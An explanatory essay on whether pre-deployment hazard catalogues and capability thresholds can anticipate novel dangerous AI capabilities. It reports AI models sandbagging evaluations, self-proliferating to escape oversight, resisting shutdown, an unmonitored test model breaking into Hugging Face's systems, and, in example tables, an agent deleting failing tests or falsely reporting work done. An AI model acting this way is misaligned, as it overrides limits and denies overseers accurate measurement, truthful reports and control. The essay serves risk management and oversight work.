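# Can Pre-deployment Catalogues of Hazards Anticipate Novel Dangerous AI Capabilities?

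## Hazard catalogues and the four ways a new capability can be missed

A hazard catalogue is a list of capabilities that an AI model might have and that could cause severe harm. A developer or regulator writes it before the model is released. Typical entries are breaking into computer networks and helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers test new models for the listed capabilities and use the results to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards. But a list can include only what its writers have thought of, and models keep gaining abilities that their developers did not plan. It is an open question whether such a list can catch a capability that nobody expected, or one that appears sooner or is stronger than expected.

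### How a model comes by its abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer makes a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. Its core is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, images or other data through the network and has it make predictions, often of the next word or piece of a word. When a prediction is inaccurate, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later predictions are slightly better. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

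The developer adapts the result through post-training, which may involve training the model further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning) or rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The developer then builds a system around the model by adding a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, access to the web, and "scaffolding", extra software that lets the model plan and use tools over many steps. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around several models. Some developers release a system through a website or a programming interface and keep the weights private. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back afterwards.

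The developer chooses the data, the training objective and the size of the network, and the model's abilities come out of the optimisation. No engineer writes a routine for unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, yet *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists both among the abilities that have improved quite suddenly in language models, though researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Even the developer has to find out what a model can do by trying it, whereas a buyer of ordinary software can look up what the program does. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to try everything, because the set of tasks a model might be good at is so large.

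### Terms

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts it, gives it suitable tools and gets it to make a real attempt. A model that can break into an outdated web server has that capability even if it declines to do so in everyday use. A propensity is what a model tends to do without anyone asking. For example, when told to repair a program that fails its tests, one model repairs the program and another deletes the tests. Either a capability or a propensity can be worrying without the other. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the examples of a model that obediently helps a criminal and one that breaks rules while trying to be helpful.

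The terms "hazard" and "risk" come from safety engineering. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take "hazard" from international standards, where it means a source of potential harm, such as high voltage. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A power line is the same hazard whether it is behind a fence or lying across a road, but the risk is much greater when it is on the road. In a catalogue of AI hazards, the capability is the hazard.

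Connecting a hazard to a harm requires a threat model, which is a causal account of how a particular person, group or system would use the capability to cause damage. CSIS pictures the harmful outcome behind a gate, which each actor must climb a ladder to reach. The rungs are resources such as money, expertise, materials and access. AI supplies only some of these. A model can write any amount of propaganda, for example, but it cannot supply an audience that trusts the source. The same model may therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a great deal but a novice without materials very little.

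A capability threshold is a level of a listed capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. One example is "The model gives a novice substantial help towards making a known biological weapon." Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold uses capability as a stand-in for risk. US aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a limit on the risk itself, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold doesn't include a probability of harm, so even a developer who measures the capability perfectly still needs a threat model to estimate the risk.

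Testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A mild example is "Make-me-say", a Google DeepMind game that Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) describe among early efforts in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word, which tests its skill at manipulation. The score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out the most the model can do. They might rewrite its instructions, or fine-tune it on conversations that worked. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound. A model that wins the game can manipulate at least that well, but a model may lose only because its testers put too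 little effort into elicitation.

### Four ways to miss

Shevlane and colleagues also published an early catalogue of nine dangerous capabilities. Their entry for cyber-offence roughly describes a model that can discover vulnerabilities in hardware, software or data, write code to exploit them, make good decisions once inside a network while evading detection, and insert subtle bugs for later use when working as a coding assistant. The entry includes no date or level of skill. Shevlane and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive and leave out generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet, even though these could contribute to harm. Developers' current lists differ in the risks they cover and in their thresholds.

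A catalogue like this can miss a new capability in four ways, and the remedy is different each time.

The capability may be unlisted, meaning the catalogue has no entry for it. Shevlane and colleagues concede that it is hard to foresee every plausible path to extreme harm, especially with highly capable models, which could find creative strategies. They also expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and a list of single capabilities has no entry for the combination. Lengthening the list is of limited help, and Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. Finding unlisted capabilities calls for people with varied expertise to explore the model without a list before release, and for someone to keep watching for surprises afterwards.

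A mistimed capability is on the list, but the people who compiled it misjudged when it would arrive or how strong it would be. For example, they expected novice-level hacking in five years and got expert-level hacking in two. Freer exploration would have helped them little, since they had already identified the capability. They needed a better capability forecast, meaning a prediction of what a future model will be able to do, and safeguards ready early enough to allow for errors in that forecast. Shevlane and colleagues suggest evaluating weaker models before a big training run, using them to try to forecast the run's result, and repeating the tests at intervals during the run.

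A capability goes undetected when the catalogue lists it and testers check for it, but the test comes back negative even though the model has it. The usual reasons are that testers gave the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, as Ziosi and colleagues note. A more unusual reason is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that researchers have observed this in experiments. The remedy is stronger elicitation, along with methods that examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

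Finally, some abilities appear only after release, when the developer has finished testing. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose overall abilities vary with the tools available. A released model that is connected to a search engine or fine-tuned on new data may be able to do things that more thorough testing of the original model would not have revealed. The developer therefore has to test again whenever the model or its tools change, monitor how people use it, and keep the means to restrict or withdraw it, which the developer loses by publishing the weights.

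Distinguishing an undetected capability from one acquired after release takes some care. Many months after OpenAI created its language model GPT-3, researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. Shevlane and colleagues classify this as a capability the model had all along without anyone realising, while Anderljung and colleagues classify the same technique as an enhancement after release. A workable rule is to ask what the testers could have done at the time. Anyone could have typed the prompt, which was a few words of plain English, so the ability was undetected. If it had depended on a tool or dataset that nobody had built yet, it would count as acquired after release.

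### What it means to anticipate a capability

The claim that a catalogue "anticipated" a capability is vague, but three measures make it more precise. Coverage is whether the catalogue has an entry that fits the capability. Resolution is how specific that entry is, such as whether it specifies the target, the level of skill, the amount of human help and the expected date. Lead time is the time between the entry's publication and the capability's first appearance.

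In an invented case, a hazard list published in June 2023 includes the entry "cyber offence". Another, published in June 2024, includes "finds and exploits unknown flaws in browsers without help by 2026", meaning by the end of that year. In March 2026, a model given only a browser's source code and a one-line instruction finds an unknown flaw and writes a working attack.

Both lists cover the event. The vague list has a lead time of 33 months, compared with 21 for the second list. The second list is better only on resolution, so a scorer who left resolution out would have to conclude that the vague list's two-word entry showed better foresight.

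The trouble with that entry becomes visible when the event changes:

| What happens | "Cyber offence" | "Finds and exploits unknown flaws in browsers without help by 2026" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model finds and exploits an unknown browser flaw unaided in March 2026 | Success | Success |
| The same thing, but not until 2029 | Success | Mistimed (wrong date) |
| By the end of 2026 models find such flaws, but an expert still has to write the attack | Success | Mistimed (wrong size) |
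| A model writes scam emails that fool trained staff | Success | Unlisted |
| No model ever does anything of the kind | Never refuted, since it has no deadline | Wrong |

An entry that fits every outcome in the table cannot help anyone tell the outcomes apart beforehand. Information theory offers a way to measure this. Someone who gave a statement probability *p* gains log₂(1/*p*) bits of information on learning that it is true. Suppose a reader in 2024 thought it 95% likely that models would soon do something that fits "cyber offence", and gave the browser claim 5%. If she trusted both entries completely, the "cyber offence" entry would give her about 0.07 bits, and an entry making the browser claim would give her about 4.3 bits, nearly sixty times as much. These probabilities, like the lists, are invented, but with any plausible ones the browser entry would still be more informative.

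A browser company that took the second entry seriously in mid-2024 could have started using AI models to look for flaws in its own code, or prepared to ship fixes in days instead of weeks, and it would have known roughly how long it had. A testing team could have turned the entry into an evaluation that gave a model the browser's code and required a working attack to pass. With only "cyber offence" to go on, both would have had to work out the target, skill level and date themselves, which is most of the work. So there is a case for counting lead time only from the first entry specific enough to act on, and by that count the 2023 list gave none.

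Specific entries turn out wrong more often than broad ones, and a list made up only of specific entries misses many hazards. The browser entry, for example, does not cover phones, power stations or fraud. A broad heading with specific, dated entries under it would do better than either kind alone, though somebody has to write those entries and keep revising them.

### Three positions

The three positions on catalogues differ mainly in emphasis. Shevlane and colleagues set out the list-and-test view, which holds that developers should name the dangerous capabilities in advance, test for each one, and use the results in deciding whether and how to train and release a model. Advocates of open-ended search want people to explore a model before release without a fixed list, because nobody can list a capability they haven't imagined. Advocates of surveillance expect some capabilities to get past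 any inspection before release, so they rely on continuous monitoring and a quick response once the model is in use. Shevlane and colleagues also want monitoring to continue after release, and Anderljung and colleagues combine risk assessment before release with a fresh assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges.

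## The case for lists, thresholds and tests

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task, so defenders of catalogues start with the harm and work back to the abilities needed to cause it. Shevlane and colleagues consider only extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and observe that harm on this scale is hard to cause. Even determined, well-resourced terrorist groups often fail. On this view, they fail because they lack something rare, such as the skill to make a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. If there are only a few such bottlenecks, only a few abilities in a model would remove them, and people can name those abilities before any model has them.

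Developers can use a list of this kind without predicting the motives of a model or its users. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. The model doesn't need every capability the harm requires, since a user can contribute some of the skills and hire people or other AI systems for the rest.

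Models are tested before release because release greatly increases their exposure to the world. Before then, the developer can delay release, change the training method, train a weaker model, or start with a few users and widen access as evidence of safety accumulates. Shevlane and colleagues would test some models even before the developer's own staff use them. A model that can plant subtle flaws in software could do damage as a coding assistant inside the developer's company.

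*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, adds an argument about cost. Some safeguards are expensive and take a long time to prepare, such as protecting a model's weights from thieves who have help from insiders. Applying them to every model would hold back harmless ones, but waiting for a disaster before applying them would be too late. An "if-then commitment" ties the safeguard to a named capability. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't. Cheap safeguards don't need such a commitment, because a developer can adopt them as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible.

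Karnofsky found that nearly all earlier proposals fell into four areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomy. That agreement is some evidence that the bottlenecks are few, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who write these lists read one another's and can end up with the same blind spots. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that a similar document from Meta informed its criteria for what to track, and that its own reports parallel Anthropic's.

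### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks is a useful case to follow from start to finish because one of its models reached the highest threshold in 2026.

The chain begins with a severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack on industrial or military systems might cause either.

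The next step is the threat model. Attackers today are limited partly because zero-days, software flaws that defenders don't know about, are scarce. Finding one in a well-protected system and turning it into a working attack takes expert labour, so a small group can't do it at scale. A model that did the experts' work would remove that limit. Engineers in older industries have formal methods for this kind of backward reasoning, but in AI much of it still rests on judgement. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that none of the threat modelling behind his own candidates had yet reached the point of an in-depth public report.

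The enabling capability follows from the threat model. Here it is finding and exploiting unknown flaws (zero-days) without an expert's help. OpenAI sets two thresholds for this capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human involved, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. In general, High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

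OpenAI runs automated evaluations and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolding available. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and can order a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory. If the scores stay below the levels set in advance, the group may decide that nothing more is necessary. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is a reason to act before test results reach the threshold.

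An invented example shows how large that safety margin has to be. Suppose a cyber evaluation has 100 tasks, and the threat modellers judge that a model able to solve 80 would be dangerous. Models are improving by 5 tasks a month, safeguards take four months to build, and users with better tools will probably get 10 more tasks out of a model than the testers did. The alarm then has to go off at

80 − (5 × 4) − 10 = 50 tasks.

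Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 70 test tasks, and safeguards take four months to prepare. If models improve by 5 tasks a month, an alarm set at 50 tasks leaves enough time. If progress doubles to 10 tasks a month, the same alarm leaves only two months, and it should have been set at 30. Because someone has to estimate the rate of improvement to place the alarm, testing against a list of hazards depends on a capability forecast even when the list is perfect.

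The last link is the safeguard, which OpenAI plans separately for a malicious user and for a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm without being told to. Against a malicious user, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or give access only to people it trusts. Against a misaligned model, it can limit what the model can access and have people and other AI systems oversee its actions. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

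In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused a significant number of research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September the company confirmed the finding. *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That is close to the wording of the April 2025 threshold. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged that Astra met it, but the threshold was still substantive and was published more than sixteen months before a model met it.

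The last step, safeguards, was less ready. For the Critical level, the 2025 framework's safeguards column contains only an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra under the existing version.

The margin failed too, in a separate incident that summer. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that starts only when the developer believes a model is dangerous fails when the developer underestimates the model. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for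 all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol, which takes roughly 20% more computing.

### What gets onto a list

The nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in May 2023 raise two kinds of worry. Cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, and political strategy would help someone who wanted to attack or dominate others. Situational awareness and self-proliferation would mainly help a model that was trying to escape oversight. A model with situational awareness knows that it is a model and can tell a test from real use. A model capable of self-proliferation can break out of its environment, earn money, rent computers and run copies of AI systems on them. Deception, long-horizon planning and AI development could serve either purpose.

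Later lists have formal entry requirements. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, and since the April 2025 version it has given a capability the full treatment of thresholds and tests only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
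- Severe: the harm meets the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using tools from around 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three "Tracked Categories" passed: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Five more became "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies without giving them their own thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Persuasion, which was on the first version's list, became neither.

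For the net-new criterion, OpenAI sensibly compares a model with the tools of 2021, so that a new model doesn't look harmless merely because last year's model already gave the same help. The final criterion excludes slow harms that society could notice and correct. Karnofsky reasons similarly about fraud, arguing that early incidents would probably lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses became catastrophic.

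Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One from 2024, which Karnofsky quotes, describes a model that significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means. In 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy referred to models that would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Karnofsky complained that words like "significantly" and "substantially" in the early entries leave much room for interpretation, so these entries had low resolution in the sense used in the previous section.

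Legislators and regulators also use lists. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies four systemic risks. It also requires developers to look for others, and the non-profit SaferAI grades companies on that search. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines catastrophic risk with a short list of things a model might do.

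| Hazard | Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Tracked | Specified | Listed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under weapons in general | Research only | Specified | Listed |
| Cyber-offence | Listed | Tracked | Specified | Listed, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
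| AI that speeds up AI research | Listed | Tracked | Not one of the four | Not listed |
| Escape from human control | Listed, as self-proliferation | Research only | Specified | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Dropped | Specified | Not listed |

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are on every list, but the lists disagree about other hazards, even when the same company wrote them. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the European and Californian rules. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in the company's older framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

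The lists also differ on how severe a harm must be to count. SB 53 sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. An unsupervised model whose cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property would meet that definition but fall far below OpenAI's. The claim that only a few abilities can lead to severe harm depends on where this bar is set. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the AI Risk Repository, a database with no such bar, and its first version had more than 700 entries from 43 earlier lists. Nobody could write a threshold and a test for each entry. The developers' lists are short mainly because the developers chose to leave out harms that were less than catastrophic, so the lists were never meant to anticipate surprises below the bar.

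### Whether OpenAI's rewrite changed its list

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Axios reports that the reason was that models were approaching or reaching thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* puts it more mildly, saying the company was "looking to evolve" the framework. Neither article reports a change of categories.

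OpenAI's publications that autumn were mostly about how to manage a dangerous model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify such practices, but conceded that the same rigour is difficult in AI because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, it arranged its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by 1 December 2026, so the three Tracked Categories of April 2025 probably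 still apply.

A move towards safety cases would matter for novel capabilities even if the hazard categories stayed the same. Developers would have to argue that proceeding with a model is safe, rather than only show that it crosses no threshold, and critics could object that the argument omits a hazard that is not on any list.

### Gaining lead time

Karnofsky calls a capability that should trigger costly safeguards a tripwire, and he offers six candidates. Two are guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging ones. Another two are greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new security flaws. The last two are greatly increasing the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent, and automating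 or dramatically accelerating AI research.

He kept the list short by choosing capabilities that might arrive fairly soon. Most are things that some human experts can already do, and he pictures the model working through a computer, as a remote employee would. These choices keep the list realistic but limit what it can anticipate. An ability that no human has can be included only if someone can express it as a quantity, such as persuasion per dollar, and the method excludes really alien abilities by design.

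For each tripwire, Karnofsky wants a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of equal difficulty. Such a test is slow and expensive, so testers would mostly use cheaper tests of skills that a model needs to pass the limit eval. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot a simple laboratory procedure can't guide an amateur through a hard one. Failing a cheaper test is therefore reassuring, provided that the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. Passing one is much less informative, so these tests provide less reassurance as models improve and pass more of them. If a model also passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the tripwire capability, and Karnofsky would have the developer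 assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds earlier warnings. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, defines a precursory capability as a smaller skill that the dangerous one requires. In cyber-offence, for example, a model might first explain a published flaw, then find a planted flaw in practice code, then find an unknown flaw in real software, and finally attack well-protected systems unaided. Apollo recommends that developers report each precursor to government AI safety institutes as soon as they identify it, and that the institutes alert one another. Developers could also attach safeguards to the precursors, so that precautions increase in steps.

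Testing for a series of precursors would have helped the browser company in the previous section more than a single threshold could. But if a model can reach the final ability without one of the supposed precursors, developers will be falsely reassured when that precursor is absent, and it is hard to prove that a skill is necessary for something no model has yet done. The steps also have to be further apart in time than the tests. A developer who tests every four months, while models take a new step every month, will get several warnings at once. Precursors also give advance warning only of dangers for which somebody has already worked out a series.

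### Hazards that nobody can test for yet

Four of OpenAI's five criteria concern the hazard itself, but the other, "measurable", depends on how well testers can currently measure it. A danger can be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still stay off the tracked list because no one has worked out how to test for it. This rule is awkward for a catalogue meant to anticipate novel capabilities, because the least familiar dangers are likely to be the ones without a good test.

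OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from the tracked list to the research list in 2025, partly because of the measurability rule. It argued that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and it also cited physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. Few people would argue that the harm is too small to track. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

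Developers reply that the research list exists for these cases. Without a test, a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and will end up either ignoring the threshold or stopping everything. So OpenAI has said it will improve the threat models for its Research Categories, develop evaluations, publish summaries where feasible, and move a category to the tracked list when it is ready. It has also planned responses for some research categories already. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI plans to find a way around it or use a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

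This reply works well for sandbagging but less well for autonomous replication, the ability to survive, spread and acquire resources while resisting shutdown. OpenAI plans to respond to autonomous replication by converting it to a Tracked Category, but it would still have to write the threshold and choose the safeguards after the warning had come. It sets no deadline for bringing any research category to maturity. A stricter rule would extend the treatment of sandbagging to the whole research list. Where testers couldn't measure a severe hazard, the developer would assume a cautious upper estimate until someone could show that it was too high. That would slow down some harmless models, which if-then commitments are supposed to avoid. How much delay is justified depends on how often unmeasurable hazards turn out to be real, which can't be determined from the research list. The list also doesn't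 cover hazards that nobody has named.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed something that would partly get around the need for names. As Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on thresholds for how capable a model is overall, and to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, would be one of the yardsticks. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

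exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2.

A limit of this kind could stop a model with a dangerous ability that is on no list, as long as the ability comes with better prediction in general. But fine-tuning and new tools can give a model new skills without making it any better at predicting text. A developer whose model reached a perplexity limit of 2 also couldn't tell from that number whether the model's new skill was in chemistry or in breaking into networks, and would still need a threat model and specific tests to know which safeguards to build.

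## Engineering methods for enumerating hazards, and how complete they are

Developers have to identify hazards to choose the right safeguards, and most do it by asking experts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks.

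To list hazards, engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power divide a system into parts, steps or commands and ask a fixed set of questions about each. The list then depends less on what people happen to think of in a meeting.

Suppose a company uses an AI coding agent that has a shell to run commands and can access the internet and the company's code repository. An engineer asks it to replace an outdated software library, and she is supposed to review its changes before they go live. A capability list would lead testers to ask whether the model could break into another company's network, but the engineering methods identify quite different hazards.

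### Prompts, guide words and failure modes

The loosest procedure is hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorming session early in a project. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, participants name hazards, the events that might trigger them, their consequences, and existing or possible controls. For example, a participant might point out that an AI agent's shell holds the password to the live customer database, so an ordinary test run could overwrite real orders. A separate test database would prevent this.

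The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) adds prompts such as "timing" and "amount", which the group turns into questions such as "What if the agent finishes at two in the morning?" and "What if it submits 300 changes in a day?" In the second case, the hazard comes mostly from the engineer, who can't read 300 changes and starts approving them unread.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts write down what each step is meant to do, then apply a standard set of guide words to find possible deviations. Here the intended step is "the agent sends one change to the repository, and it goes live after review."

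| Guide word | Departure from the intended step | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | The agent reports the change as sent but sends nothing | A known security flaw stays open while everyone thinks the agent has fixed it |
| More | The agent rewrites 400 files to repair one | The engineer skims the change and misses an error |
| Less | The agent sends half the change | Old and new code run together and corrupt data |
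| As well as | The agent sends a password file along with the code | Everyone with access to the repository can read the passwords |
| Reverse | The agent restores an older version | A flaw that the company had fixed comes back |
| Other than | The agent sends the change to a public copy of the repository | Outsiders can read the company's code |
| Early | The change goes live before the engineer has read it | Customers run unreviewed code |

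A model that had failed every test of cyber-offence could still cause any of these. Analysts can check that they applied every guide word to every step, but they can't check that the "other than" row includes everything that belongs in it.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of the system, such as the shell, the network filter or the human reviewer. Analysts list the ways each part can fail, with causes, effects and controls. Many teams then rank the failures by a risk priority number, which is severity × probability × difficulty of detection, each usually on a ten-point scale. A network filter that lets through a forbidden address might score 8 × 3 × 8 = 192. A shell that often hangs might score 3 × 8 × 8 = 192, so the two failures would rank equally.

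Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why this arithmetic is unreliable. The scores are ranks, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. Adding one point of severity to each failure raises the filter's score to 216 and the shell's to 256, so the team would repair the shell first, even though its failure is only a nuisance. The list of failures can still be useful when the ranking is wrong.

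### Trees, and accidents in which nothing breaks

To build a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted event and work backwards to its causes. A leak of customer passwords, for example, might require both that the agent puts them in an outgoing message and that the network filter fails to stop it. If those have yearly probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50, and are independent, the combined probability is 1 in 5,000. But one careless edit to a configuration file might both expose the passwords and switch off the filter, in which case the true probability is close to that of the edit. An event tree works forwards from an initial event. If the agent downloads a tampered library, the tree branches on whether the scanner, the engineer and the filter each catch it, giving eight paths, each with a probability.

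Probabilistic risk assessment combines such trees with failure rates to estimate how often each kind of accident will happen and how bad it will be, but the estimate covers only the branches that analysts included in the trees.

Fault trees work best when accidents come from parts that break, but parts can also cause an accident together while each works as specified. Investigators think this is probably what happened to NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. As its landing legs unfolded, their sensors gave a brief false signal, as such sensitive sensors can. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface, and the lander crashed.

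Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant for accidents like this. Analysts treat safety as a problem of control, and work through four stages:

1. They name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as "unreviewed code can reach customers".
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
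3. For every command, they ask how it could become unsafe.
4. For each unsafe command, they work out why it might happen.

At the third stage there are four kinds of unsafe control action, which Thomas (2013), an engineer who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, lists in training slides. A necessary command is missing, someone gives an unsafe one, a safe one comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. In the example, the engineer can tell the agent to stop, and the agent can tell the computer to delete old files:

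| Kind of unsafe action | Engineer's order to stop | Agent's command to delete old files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | She lets the agent carry on while it damages a database | Customer data remain that the company had promised to erase |
| Given when unsafe | She stops the agent halfway through a database change, and the database no longer works | The agent deletes files that another program needs |
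| Too early, too late or out of order | The order arrives after the change has gone live | The agent deletes the originals before the backup has finished |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | She lets the agent resume before anyone has found the cause | A clean-up job keeps running after the task ends and deletes new files |

At the fourth stage, analysts might ask why she didn't give the order to stop. Perhaps her only feedback is a summary that the agent writes, and it looks fine. In STPA terms, her process model (her picture of what she controls) would then be wrong. A command log that the agent can't edit would help, and installing it doesn't require knowing which command will do the damage.

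That last property matters for novel capabilities, because an entry such as "the operator doesn't intervene because she believes the agent can't do this" fits any ability she didn't expect. OpenAI's 2026 accident with Hugging Face followed this pattern, since the company had underestimated its model and left it unmonitored. The entry has low resolution in the sense used earlier, though. OpenAI could have used it as a reason to monitor the model regardless, but not to predict which ability would appear or when.

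### Attempts to use the methods on frontier AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed a leading international standard and the practices of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They found more than 100 techniques and selected ten. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, structured expert forecasting and matrices of likelihood against consequence, and only "encouraged" STPA. They thought fault and event trees on their own were too simple for catastrophic AI risks, because the trees reduce interacting causes to a sequence of yes-or-no events. They warned that even all ten techniques together would not be enough, and that companies would still need to test models for dangerous capabilities.

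They excluded methods for keeping people reliable at routine tasks because, in 2023, no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They wanted companies to reconsider these methods if employees came to oversee dangerous systems. They also excluded many methods for hardware reliability, which they wanted companies to reconsider if developers used one AI system to keep another in check. OpenAI's safeguards now include oversight by people and by other AI systems, so it is probably time to reconsider both groups of methods.

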